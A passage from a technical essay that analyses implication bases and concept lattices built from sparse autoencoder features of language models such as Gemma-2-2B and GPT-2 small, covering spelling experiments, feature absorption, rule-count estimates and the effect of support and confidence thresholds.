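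The inputs are the 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments) in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, apart from a possible leading space. Each token followed two lines of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the SAEs take as input the model's activations at that token after layer 12. Half of the SAEs are ReLU and half are Top-K. They have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and each size comes in six levels of sparsity. The mean number of active features per token ranges from 18 to 694 across the SAEs.

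Spelling makes a good test because the labels are exact and nested. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The model's activations also contain information about the first letter, which a linear classifier can predict from them with 95.8 per cent accuracy.

### Matching a label to a node

The normal way to look up the letter s in a concept lattice is to collect the features that are active on every token starting with s, then find all the tokens on which those features are active together. The lattice contains the letter if these are exactly the s tokens. On real activations, the first step usually fails because an average letter has about 6,500 tokens, and useful features rarely fire on every one of them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the exact method to pairs of nested labels, the larger label had no node in 96 per cent of the pairs.

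They therefore relaxed the condition. A feature covers a label if it fires on at least 70 per cent of the label's tokens. The label's smallest cover is the covering feature that fires on the fewest tokens overall, and the label's node is the set of tokens on which that feature fires. A label has no node if no feature covers it or if its smallest cover fires on more than half of all tokens. They chose the nodes using 80 per cent of the tokens and measured the results on the rest.

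The exact method intersects all the covers, but this stops working once a cover may miss some tokens. Two features that each fire on 70 per cent of a letter's tokens may fire together on only 40 per cent of them, and further covers can reduce the overlap more. With intersections, the node contained less than 70 per cent of its own letter's tokens in 84 per cent of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99 per cent for ReLU SAEs. A node based on one feature is still part of the lattice, but it matches the label only approximately.

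### Letters and prefixes

The 36 SAEs and 26 letters give 936 cases. In only 5 per cent of them, the node roughly matched the letter, meaning that it covered the letter's tokens and at least 70 per cent of its own tokens started with that letter. The most common result, in 55 per cent of cases, was a node that covered nearly all of the letter's tokens and did not cover any other letter, but was 2.7 times as large as it should have been. The node for b, for instance, included "getBean" and "listBox".

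The extra tokens often had the letter in second place. Each letter's node contained 25 to 90 per cent of the tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3 to 27 per cent of those with it in neither position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these features mean roughly "this letter is near the start", though no simple description they tried scored above 0.65 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1.

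They then tested whether nodes preserve the nesting of labels. The labels included letters, two- and three-letter prefixes, capitalisation and word lists such as weekdays. These form 1,614 nested pairs, or 58,104 cases across the 36 SAEs. If the labels themselves were the features of a table, each pair would give an implication with no exceptions, such as st → s. The results below use nodes in place of labels. The last column replaces each prefix with a same-sized random subset of its letter.

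| Outcome for the two nodes | All pairs | Prefix and letter | Random subset and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly nested, like the labels | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Merged | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Not nested in either direction | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Nested in the wrong direction | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Larger label has no node | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

When two labels merge, the smaller one usually has no feature of its own. In one SAE, for example, wa and w have the same node, so there is no rule to write between them. Most random subsets that could merge also do, so merging is weak evidence about spelling.

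The pairs that are not nested are more interesting because random subsets rarely produce them. In the same SAE, the w feature covers the tokens that start with tw, which have a w near the start. It fires on fewer tokens than the t feature, so the node of tw comes from the w feature, and only 6 per cent of that node lies inside the node of t. The labels form a tree in which tw belongs under t, but in the SAE a prefix can belong under both of its letters. Similarly, the node of a word list such as weekdays was not nested with the node of its group, such as time, in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for random subsets.

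A pair that stays nested may still not give an implication, because a node counts as lying inside another if 70 per cent of its tokens do. In one of the larger SAEs, 72 per cent of the tokens in the feature for sw lie in the feature for s. The rule from the sw feature to the s feature therefore has a confidence of 0.72, so the canonical basis would leave it out. An exact basis for these tables would probably contain very little of the spelling hierarchy.

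The results were better when Zhang and colleagues started from features instead of labels. They matched each feature to the other feature that fires on the fewest tokens overall while still firing on at least 70 per cent of the first feature's tokens. This match gives the most specific rule with one feature on each side and a confidence of at least 0.7. The features for Reuters and CNN, for example, were both matched to a feature for news media. When the broader feature fired on under 1 per cent of tokens, it was a more general version of the narrower one in 70 per cent of the pairs tested. However, 87 per cent of the features that had a broader match were matched to one that fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and in that group the broader feature was a more general version in only 3 per cent of the pairs tested. So for most features, even the most specific rule of this kind has an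 uninformative conclusion.

### Combinations of two features

The premise of an implication can combine several features, so it also matters whether combinations have a recognisable meaning. Zhang and colleagues selected 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as they would by chance. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 tokens on which both features fired and 30 others, and asked it for a description of at most 20 words. In a separate query, the model had to pick out unseen tokens using only the description. These descriptions, which they call rules, are sentences about tokens rather than implications between features.

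For 37 of the 120 intersections, or 31 per cent, the description had an F1 score above 0.7. In one case, a feature for ancient peoples and places and a feature for words meaning "outdated" fired together on words about ancient times. In another, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of arranging and sorting fired together on verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete. The language model could not describe any pattern in six of the 120 intersections, even though some of those pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

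The tokens on which only one feature of a pair fired were much harder to describe, with a success rate of 1 to 4 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for implications, which can join features with "and" but cannot require a feature to be inactive. The pairs were not typical, though, because most pairs of SAE features never fire together.

### Absorption between overlapping features

In the London example, absorption kept the city feature from firing on the sentence about London, so the table no longer contained the rule that London is a city. This assumes that the absorbing feature is a special case of the one that fails to fire. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption with a method from Chanin and colleagues, which searches for tokens whose first letter the linear classifier gets right even though none of the letter's main features fires and some other feature supplies the information.

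Thirty-one of the SAEs contained a total of 7,067 absorbing features, and none lay inside the letter's main feature. Absorption partly guarantees this result, because the main feature does not fire on the tokens that the other feature absorbs. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing features fire do not start with the letter, which absorption could not have caused.

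In one Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features and K = 40, the main feature for s misses 682 of the test tokens that start with s. One other feature absorbs 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". That feature fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56 per cent start with s. The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "RestController". It responds to the letter sequence st, which overlaps with "s near the start" but is not a special case of it. Even without absorption, a rule from the st feature to the s feature would probably have had exceptions, so absorption lowered the rule's confidence but probably did not remove an implication.

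Absorption is also spread over many features. A typical absorbing feature accounts for about 1 per cent of the tokens that the main feature misses. In the sparser Top-K SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 features, the absorbing features together account for 50 to 71 per cent of these tokens.

The amount of absorption in a Top-K SAE depends on K. In the largest Top-K SAEs, absorption affected 22 to 32 per cent of correctly classified tokens at K = 20 and K = 40, while no Top-K SAE with K of at least 160 exceeded 2.4 per cent. This is partly because only the K highest-scoring features can fire on a token. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a narrower feature for the letter fires and the main one does not. At K = 20, the main feature still had a positive score on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, but 20 other features scored higher. A blank in the table of a Top-K SAE can therefore mean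 only that K other features scored higher. With a larger K, the main feature fires alongside narrower ones more often, and the table contains different rules about the same model.

### How many concepts a dictionary can name

If single features rarely match human concepts, combinations may do better. Zhang and colleagues prove a simple limit on the number of concepts that combinations can represent. Suppose a dictionary has d features, and each concept in a collection $\mathcal{C}$ has its own nonempty set of at most $k_c$ features, with no two concepts using the same set. Then

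$$|\mathcal{C}| \le \sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_c,\,d)} \binom{d}{j}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of available feature sets. With one feature per concept, a million concepts need a million features. With at most two, the limit is d(d + 1)/2 concepts, which is 998,991 for 1,413 features and 1,000,405 for 1,414, so a million concepts need at least 1,414 features. With at most three, the minimum falls to 182.

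The theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,414 features are enough. A pair of features can represent a concept only if both fire on the relevant inputs, and different concepts need pairs that fire together on different inputs. In a large sparse dictionary, most pairs never fire together. These pairs can't represent concepts, but a complete list of implications still has to account for them.

### Two billion pairs that never fire together

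The following estimate is not from Zhang and colleagues, although the numbers match one of their SAEs. It makes three assumptions:

- The dictionary has 65,536 features.
- Exactly 40 of them are active on each of the 168,964 tokens.
- Every single feature is closed, so no feature always brings another with it.

Each token activates 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of features. Even if no pair ever occurred twice, the tokens would contain only

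$$168{,}964 \times 780 = 131{,}791{,}920$$

pairs. The dictionary has

$$\binom{65{,}536}{2} = 2{,}147{,}450{,}880$$

pairs, so at least 2,015,658,960 of them, or 94 per cent, never occur. This does not require the features to be independent, unlike the estimate for random tables in an earlier section.

Each missing pair is a pseudo-intent, for the same reason as UF in the London table. No token activates both features, so the closure of the pair is the set of all 65,536 features. Each feature on its own is closed by assumption, and the empty set is closed because it is the intersection of two closed single-feature sets. As before, every complete list of rules needs a separate rule for each missing pair.

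The canonical basis therefore has more than two billion rules of this kind, all vacuous. They record only which pairs of features never fire together in the sample. The table has 6,758,560 marks, or about one for every 300 of these rules, so printing the table would convey the same information in much less space.

The third assumption is the weakest. A feature that fires on only one token implies the 39 other features active there, so it is not closed. A feature that never fires implies every other feature. In both cases the feature is a pseudo-intent by itself, and no pair containing it can be a pseudo-intent, so a single rule may replace tens of thousands of others. Such features may be common in this experiment. Of the about 1.03 million features in the 36 SAEs, only 269,580 fired on at least 30 but no more than half of the training tokens.

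If the same share of this dictionary, about 17,116 features, were closed, those features would form about 146 million pairs. Even if every pair that occurs in the table were among them, more than 14 million would be missing from the table, and each would need its own rule. The actual number of missing pairs should be higher, because the same pairs occur on many tokens.

A larger sample would remove many of these rules. In principle, every pair of features could occur within about 2.75 million tokens, and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) say in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. But there are 46.9 trillion sets of three features, and 500 million tokens with 40 active features each can contain at most 4.9 trillion of them. If every pair were closed in such a table, the basis would need about 42 trillion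 rules with three features in the premise. As with the random tables, more data can replace short accidental rules with a larger number of longer ones.

### Other dictionaries for the same model

Nothing in the two-billion estimate depends on Gemma-2-2B. The same three assumptions would give the same number for a different language model, or for one with random weights. For Gemma-2-2B itself, the number changes completely with the size of the dictionary. With the same tokens and 40 active features on each, the minimum number of missing pairs is:

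| Features in the dictionary | Pairs of features | Pairs certain to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8,386,560 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 134,209,536 | 2,417,616 |
| 65,536 | 2,147,450,880 | 2,015,658,960 |

The number of active features matters just as much. If 160 features were active on each token, the tokens could contain at most 2,149,222,080 pairs, slightly more than the largest dictionary has, so the guaranteed minimum would fall to zero for that dictionary too. Many pairs would still be missing in practice, but counting alone would no longer prove it.

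The content of the basis also changes from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one between the SAEs, once by the directions the features read from and once by the directions they write to. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

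Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. Larger dictionaries and values of K reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Top-K SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs.

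Ghosh and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the amount of training data for SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Zhang's group used. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29 per cent of its features had a close match in the other SAE. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the share was 2 per cent.

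A rule in the basis can carry over to a second dictionary only if all its features have counterparts there. If 29 per cent of features do, both features have counterparts in about 8 per cent of pairs. More than 90 per cent of the rules about missing pairs would then have no equivalent, even though both SAEs describe the same activations about equally well.

Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change between training runs lie in subspaces that stay much the same. Different runs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it into different features. An implication basis can't express this similarity, because its rules are about individual features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a fraction of the data eventually yields the same dictionary as training on all of it, but only under several conditions,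 including that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of the features. Without something like this condition, "the canonical basis of the model's features" doesn't refer to one particular list.

### Lattices of other networks

Researchers built lattices from neural activity long before SAEs became popular. *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2008) used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. One of its tables had 310 images as inputs and 16 brain cells as features, with a mark wherever a cell's response was probably above a threshold. General groups such as human and cartoon faces tended to share only a few active cells, while some individual monkey faces activated seven or more. Endres and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail.

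They also compared artificial codes for ten stimuli and ten cells, and found that denser codes produced much larger lattices. If each stimulus activates only its own cell, the result is the table from an earlier section, which has 12 closed sets and 45 rules. Very sparse activity can therefore make the lattice small while filling the rule list with vacuous rules, as in the estimate for Gemma-2-2B.

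Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, built lattices from the last hidden layer of image networks, without using SAEs. They gave each neuron two features, one for activations above a threshold and one for all others. For networks trained to recognise fruit and vegetables, 16 neurons produced between 126,487 and 134,100 closed sets. With only the first feature for each neuron, the same activations produced between 5,200 and 6,573. They point out that one can compute implications without first constructing the whole lattice, which would matter for larger layers.

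Other work applies lattices to a network's predictions or its training. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) builds a lattice from a table of the probabilities language models give when filling in blanks in sentences about, for example, what an animal can do. This lattice describes relations between words, not between internal features. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses a lattice of known classes and attributes to guide the training of image networks.

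A brief literature search found no published canonical basis for a table of SAE features. The closest proposal is *Logical validation of neural networks* (López Rodríguez, de las Peñas Cabrera and Hernández Solano, 2025), a research plan without results. To score one of a network's predictions, the proposed method makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the network's prediction for each. The canonical basis of this small table is supposed to capture the network's local rules. The score is the share of those rules that also hold in the original training data.

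Vacuous rules could distort this score. If a combination of properties is common in the training data but missing from the altered copies, the local basis would contain a rule that is false in the training data. The score would then fall because there were too few copies, regardless of what the network had learned.

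## Rule lists for the attention features of GPT-2 small

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rule lists for the features of a language model in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, though they didn't compute a basis. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The rules specify which features going into a head activate a given feature of its output, so they describe a step in the model's computation, unlike the rules in a table of features from a single SAE.

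### How a head becomes a list of rules

Let $x_i$ be the vector that represents token i. At token t, the head's output is

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,W_V x_i,$$

where the attention weights $a_{t,i}$ are positive and add up to 1, and the matrix $W_V$ determines what information the head copies. Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every head and used existing SAEs for the inputs. If we replace each $x_i$ with its SAE features and ignore the reconstruction error, the activation of one output feature becomes

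$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,v_k\Big).$$

Here $f_k(x_i)$ is the activation of input feature k on token i. The value score $v_k$ is a fixed number that measures how strongly k promotes the output feature. The attention weights also break down into features:

$$a_{t,i}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,s_{qk}\Big).$$

The attention score $s_{qk}$ measures how much a query feature q, active on the current token, and a key feature k, active on token i, together draw attention to token i. Both kinds of score are computed from the weights of the model and the SAEs, without running the model on any text.

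A key feature k and a query feature q with a high attention score and a positive value score give a skip-gram rule: if k is active on an earlier token and q on the current one, the output feature is active. One feature in the first layer fires on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-scoring pair has "If" as the key and "then" as the query, and the resulting rule explains most of the feature's behaviour. Another feature fires in texts about cars and needs a longer list of rules, with pairs such as "vehicle ... sober" and "truck ... seat".

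Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. One feature fires on "com" at the end of a web address, using the pair "://" and "com". The key "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. The word "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score of −0.007, so it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing. If both key features have an activation of 1 and the two tokens each receive half of the attention, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 0.119 to 0.056. About 94 per cent of this drop comes from the attention that "://" loses, and the rest comes from the negative value score. Whether the feature switches off completely depends on the SAE's bias, which the formula omits.

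Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A head can count if it attends to the beginning of the text by default. Suppose the beginning and each "games" token attract equal attention, and other tokens attract none. Then "games" receives half of the attention if it occurs once, two thirds if twice and three quarters if three times. An output feature that needs a share above 0.6 would fire only if "games" has occurred at least twice.

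### What about 100 rules can predict

The input SAEs have 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of key and query features for each output feature. The method narrows these to 10,000 by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks these pairs either by the product of the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much the output feature's activation on a small set of texts would change if the pair's attention score were slightly larger.

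Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 features from each head, excluding rarely active features. For each feature, they took the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes on which it was inactive, and split them evenly between training and evaluation. (The paper's appendix gives 150 of each and a three-way split.) A rule list predicts that the feature is active if at least one of the list's pairs occurs. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the list predicts.

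Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by score, but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and had lower F1 scores, possibly because the input SAEs were less suitable there.

To find absence rules, they took each feature's best pair and looked for a distractor, a word such as "twitter" that has a higher attention score than the key and a negative value score. According to the abstract, more than a quarter of first-layer features have absence rules, while according to the introduction, more than a third have a distractor. The share is higher in later layers. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples with a feature's pattern also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active on those examples. In the first layer, they also inserted one to four copies of the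 distractor at the start of texts, and the average activation fell further with each copy.

The balanced test makes the rules look more reliable than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose a list fires on 90 per cent of the active cases and 5 per cent of the inactive ones. Its precision is 95 per cent in a balanced sample, but only 15 per cent on ordinary text if the feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that random inactive examples rarely resemble the active ones, so the test seldom detects a rule that fires too often.

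An implication must have a confidence of 1, so even 95 per cent would be too low. Recall also differs from completeness. Perfect recall means that whenever the output feature is active, at least one of the listed patterns is present. This rule has "or" in its conclusion, so a complete list of implications need not include it.

### Twenty-nine million rules for 144 heads

The SAE for each head has 2,048 features. If every feature needs 100 rules, the list for the whole model has

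$$144\times 2{,}048\times 100=29{,}491{,}200$$

rules. This is more than the number of weights in the matrices that the rules describe. A head in GPT-2 small has three matrices of 64 × 768 weights for its queries, keys and values, so the 144 heads have 21,233,664 such weights in total.

The estimate is rough because it extends the result for frequently active features to all features, and rare ones may need fewer rules. Features in later layers often need more than 100 rules. The estimate is also not a lower bound, since nobody looked for the shortest list. A different vocabulary could shorten the list, for example by treating "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" as one feature.

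The list also leaves out much of the model. It has no rules for the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, and it doesn't cover the SAEs' reconstruction error or the cases that the rules predict wrongly. It treats each head in isolation, although later heads use the results of earlier ones. If a feature in a later layer has 100 rules, each naming two features from an earlier layer, each with 100 rules of its own, then writing the later feature's rules in terms of the earlier layer's inputs would take 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, patterns.

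### Absence and "not active" features

Skip-gram rules fit into a feature table with one row per token. For one head, the table needs 2,048 columns for the output features, 24,576 for the features active on the current token, and another 24,576 for the features active on that token or any earlier one. Each skip-gram rule becomes an implication with two features in its premise. Absence rules don't fit, because a premise can't require a feature to be inactive. Classical formal concept analysis has no mechanism for negation, as Pan (2026) notes in *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation*.

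One remedy is to add a "not active" feature for each existing feature, which doubles the vocabulary from 51,200 to 102,400. A smaller table shows the effect. Let T mean that "twitter" has occurred and U that the web-address feature is active. Consider only tokens where the pattern "://" and "com" is present, and assume that "twitter" always silences U. Writing ¬T for "T is not active", the enlarged table is:

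| Input | T | U | ¬T | ¬U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary web address | | × | × | |
| A Twitter address | × | | | × |

With only T and U, all four subsets are closed and the canonical basis is empty. With the two new features, it has four rules:

- ¬T → U
- T → ¬U
- U → ¬T
- ¬U → T

The rule ¬T → U means that the feature fires when "twitter" is absent. The rules T → ¬U and U → ¬T are logically equivalent, but forward chaining can't derive one from the other because it treats U and ¬U as unrelated features, so the basis must list both. In *Simplifying Implications with Positive and Negative Attributes*, Pérez-Gámez, López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) use a logic that can derive a rule from its contrapositive, so ¬T → U and T → ¬U are enough. They also warn that doubling the table can produce a huge number of redundant rules.

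Some of the extra rules contain no information about the data. If T and U were independent and all four combinations occurred, the original basis would be empty, but the enlarged one would have two vacuous rules: T and ¬T together imply everything, and so do U and ¬U.

*Optimization in Engine Design via Formal Concept Analysis using Negative Attributes* (Rodríguez-Jiménez, Cordero and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that avoids such contradictory sets without doubling the table, but it still has to check the table up to $3^n-2^n$ times for n features. For 20 features, this is up to about 3.5 billion checks, although the original features have only about a million subsets.

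Sparsity keeps some bases small, and adding negated features removes it. Most SAE features are nearly always inactive, so their negations are nearly always active, like the features that produce the exponential basis in Kuznetsov's table. Swapping the marks and blanks in his table with 60 inputs and 41 features gives a sparse table, in which each input activates either one feature or three. Its canonical basis has 820 rules, one for each pair of features. Adding the "not active" features restores the original columns, and the basis grows to at least 1,048,576 rules.

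With the richer logic of Pérez-Gámez and colleagues, 41 rules are enough to derive those million rules, just as 41 rules with "or" were enough in the earlier discussion of the table. The minimum number of rules therefore also depends on which methods of inference are allowed.

### Counts and sums

An implication can't express a number, so a counting rule needs features such as "'games' has occurred at least twice". The SAEs on the attention heads were trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so covering every possible count would take 64 threshold features for each of the 24,576 input features, or about 1.57 million in total. The basis would also need about 1.55 million rules to relate these thresholds, such as the rule that anything that has occurred at least three times has also occurred at least twice.

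Comparing two counts is harder. Friedman and colleagues cite a construction in which a head balances parentheses by subtracting the number of closing ones from the number of opening ones. Suppose a feature is active when opening parentheses outnumber closing ones. With threshold features and their negations, one rule covers "at least one opening and no closing", another covers "at least two opening and at most one closing", and so on. A sequence of 64 tokens requires 32 rules. None is redundant, because the case with i + 1 opening and i closing parentheses needs its own rule for each i from 0 to 31.

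A similar problem arises when several pairs of features contribute to the same attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The relevant heads match "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately match features for the names of aunts and uncles on both tokens, and the two contributions add up. If an output feature needed any three of ten equally strong pairs, skip-gram rules with one pair each would be wrong, and a correct list would need 120 rules with three pairs each.

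A programming language can express negation and counting directly. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict from the text alone where a head attends. With one program per head, GPT-2 small needs 144 programs, although each can be much longer than a rule. The programs don't predict which output features the head activates, so they cover only part of what the 29 million rules describe. The average overlap between predicted and actual attention in GPT-2 was 69 per cent according to the paper's main text, but 61 per cent according to its appendix. Many of the heads that the programs matched well attend mainly to the first token.

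### Rules from weights and rules from co-activation

A rule read from a model's weights can connect features that never occur together. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The study attributes such weights to the model's limited space, which forces unrelated connections to share the same parameters. A list ranked by weight would put "IN → utions" first, while a table of tokens and their successors would show that the two never occur together.

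The score-based ranking of Friedman and colleagues has the same weakness. The gradient ranking avoids it because a pair that never occurs in the sample texts has a gradient of zero. This probably helps explain why the gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules.

Their predictions also require a rule's attention score to be above zero, but zero has no special meaning here because attention weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated similar scores for Llama-3.1-8B, and the totals were negative in nearly every layer. Even so, removing features selected using these scores changed the next layer's attention far more than removing comparison features.

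When two features always occur together, as in the earlier example of London and Britain, rules read from co-activation can't show which one has the effect. Scores sometimes can, for instance if a head attends to "://" but not to the "http" before it.

Discarding unimportant weights does not necessarily make the list short. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs produces about 331 million weights. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, removing the 85 per cent of these weights that least affected the model's predictions increased its loss by only 0.1 nats. That still left about 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters.

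## What support and confidence thresholds leave out

The rule lists people read are usually much shorter than a canonical basis, because whoever compiles them discards rules that are too rare or have too many exceptions. Even strict thresholds may leave too many rules. In *Intelligent Structuring and Reducing of Association Rules with Formal Concept Analysis*, Stumme, Taouil and colleagues mention a census table with 10,000 rows and 73 attributes that has more than two million rules with support and confidence of at least 90 per cent. Many of those rules follow from others, so Stumme and colleagues combine the thresholds with a basis. The resulting list is short, but its length depends heavily on the thresholds, and it leaves out some mechanisms.

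### Frequent closed sets and two kinds of basis

The first step is to keep only the closed sets whose support reaches a chosen minimum. These form an iceberg lattice, the top part of the full concept lattice. Stumme, Taouil and colleagues (2002), in *Computing Iceberg Concept Lattices with TITANIC*, tried this on a version of the Mushroom data with 32,086 closed sets. A minimum of 55 per cent leaves 32 of them, and a minimum of 85 per cent leaves seven. Every mushroom is either edible or poisonous, but neither label applies to 55 per cent of them, so even the lower minimum removes the distinction that most people would look for first.

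In the six-input London table that includes Manchester, a floor of two inputs leaves five of the eight closed sets: the empty set, C, U, F and CU. It removes all four exact rules in the canonical basis, because each has a support of at most one sixth. An empty list of rules would normally mean that the features are independent. To prevent this misreading, the basis that Stumme and colleagues define for exact rules includes a second list, of the infrequent sets where the rules stop. Here these are L, P, CF and UF, and any set containing one of them occurs on fewer than two inputs. Together the two lists are equivalent to a canonical basis for the smaller lattice, and no shorter pair of lists would do. They have four entries in total, as many as the original basis had rules.

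For rules with exceptions, Stumme and colleagues use a version of Luxenburger's basis. It contains one rule for each pair of neighbouring closed sets in the iceberg lattice, meaning two nested sets with no other closed set between them. In the London table with the same floor, the rules and their confidences are:

- ∅ → C, 4/6
- ∅ → U, 3/6
- ∅ → F, 2/6
- C → U, 2/4
- U → C, 2/3

Multiplying the confidences along a path through the lattice gives the confidence of any other rule. Lowering the minimum support to one input adds CU → L, which has a confidence of 1/2, and other rules. The confidence of U → L is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which matches the inputs, since L is active on one of the three that activate U.

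Luxenburger's original basis is smaller still, because some of these confidences can be calculated from the others. For example, ∅ → U and U → C together imply that C and U are both active on a third of the inputs. Since C is active on two thirds, C → U must have a confidence of 1/2. In general, a lattice of n closed sets needs only n − 1 partial rules, as long as no confidence threshold has removed any rules. Ten independent features that occur in every combination therefore need 1,023 partial rules, although their canonical basis is empty. The number of partial rules also grows whenever the model produces a new closed set, whereas the canonical basis can shrink.

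A support threshold just above zero removes only vacuous rules, but even this can change which of two tables looks more complex. In *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata*, Hanika, Marx and Stumme (2019) computed canonical bases for parts of Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. The features are properties an entry may have, such as "mother" or "award received".

| Part of Wikidata | Rules in canonical basis | Rules whose premise occurs |
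|---|---|---|
| Time | 27 | 0 |
| Awards | 280 | 17 |
| Mathematics | 752 | 71 |
| Spacecraft | 157 | 125 |
| Family | 46 | 46 |

The awards table has six times as many rules as the family table, but only about a third as many once the vacuous ones are removed.

Hanika and colleagues also computed Luxenburger bases with a minimum support of 0.01 per cent and a minimum confidence of 0.6. One of the rules is that mathematical entries with an input set and a domain also have a codomain. It holds for eight of the nine relevant entries, and the ninth, "inverse function", was missing a statement. The canonical basis omits the rule because of that one gap. A list of rules that allows exceptions can still be long. The Luxenburger basis for Wiki44k had 359,745 rules, which Hanika and colleagues attribute to the dataset's mixture of unrelated properties.

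### Partial rules do not chain

Forward chaining is safe for implications but not for partial rules. Suppose A is active on 100 inputs and B on 1,000, and 90 inputs activate both. A → B then has confidence 0.9. If C is active on 900 of B's inputs, B → C also has confidence 0.9. But the 100 B inputs without C may include all 90 that have A, and C may also be inactive on A's other ten inputs. In that case A → C has confidence 0, although multiplying the two confidences gives 0.81.

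Multiplying confidences worked in the London table because each step's premise included the earlier features. Here the step after A → B should be AB → C, which has confidence 0, not B → C.

The worst case depends on how common the features are. Let A → B have confidence a and B → C confidence b, and let A and B be active on $n_A$ and $n_B$ inputs. B → C has $(1-b)\,n_B$ exceptions, and all of them might fall on inputs with A. So the confidence of A → C is at least

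$$a-(1-b)\,\frac{n_B}{n_A}.$$

If both confidences are 0.9, this guarantees 0.8 when A and B are equally common, but nothing once B is nine times as common as A. General features are usually much more common than specific ones, so this problem probably arises often when A is a special case of B.

### A common rule, a rare trigger and an exception

Friedman and colleagues introduce absence rules with a made-up example in which a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", unless the city is Montreal. To see how thresholds work in a simplified version, suppose that in a million tokens a feature for Canadian cities is active on 50,000, and a feature for the English language is active on 46,000 of those. The rule city → English then has a support of 4.6 per cent and a confidence of 0.92. Now suppose a rare trigger feature fires on only 40 tokens and always activates some other feature.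 That rule has a confidence of 1 but a support of only 0.004 per cent.

A support floor of 0.1 per cent requires 1,000 tokens, so it keeps the city rule and drops the trigger rule. Requiring rules to have no exceptions does the opposite, because the city rule has 4,000 and the trigger rule has none. The floor is sensible for predicting ordinary tokens, since dropping the trigger rule affects at most 40 of them. It is a bad choice for finding out which mechanisms the model contains, because a mechanism can matter a great deal even if the sample rarely activates it.

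A support floor of 0.1 per cent excludes many features from a large SAE. If 40 features are active on each token, at most 40,000 features can each be active on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, at least 25,536 therefore can't appear in any rule. With a floor of 1 per cent, at most 4,000 features can appear.

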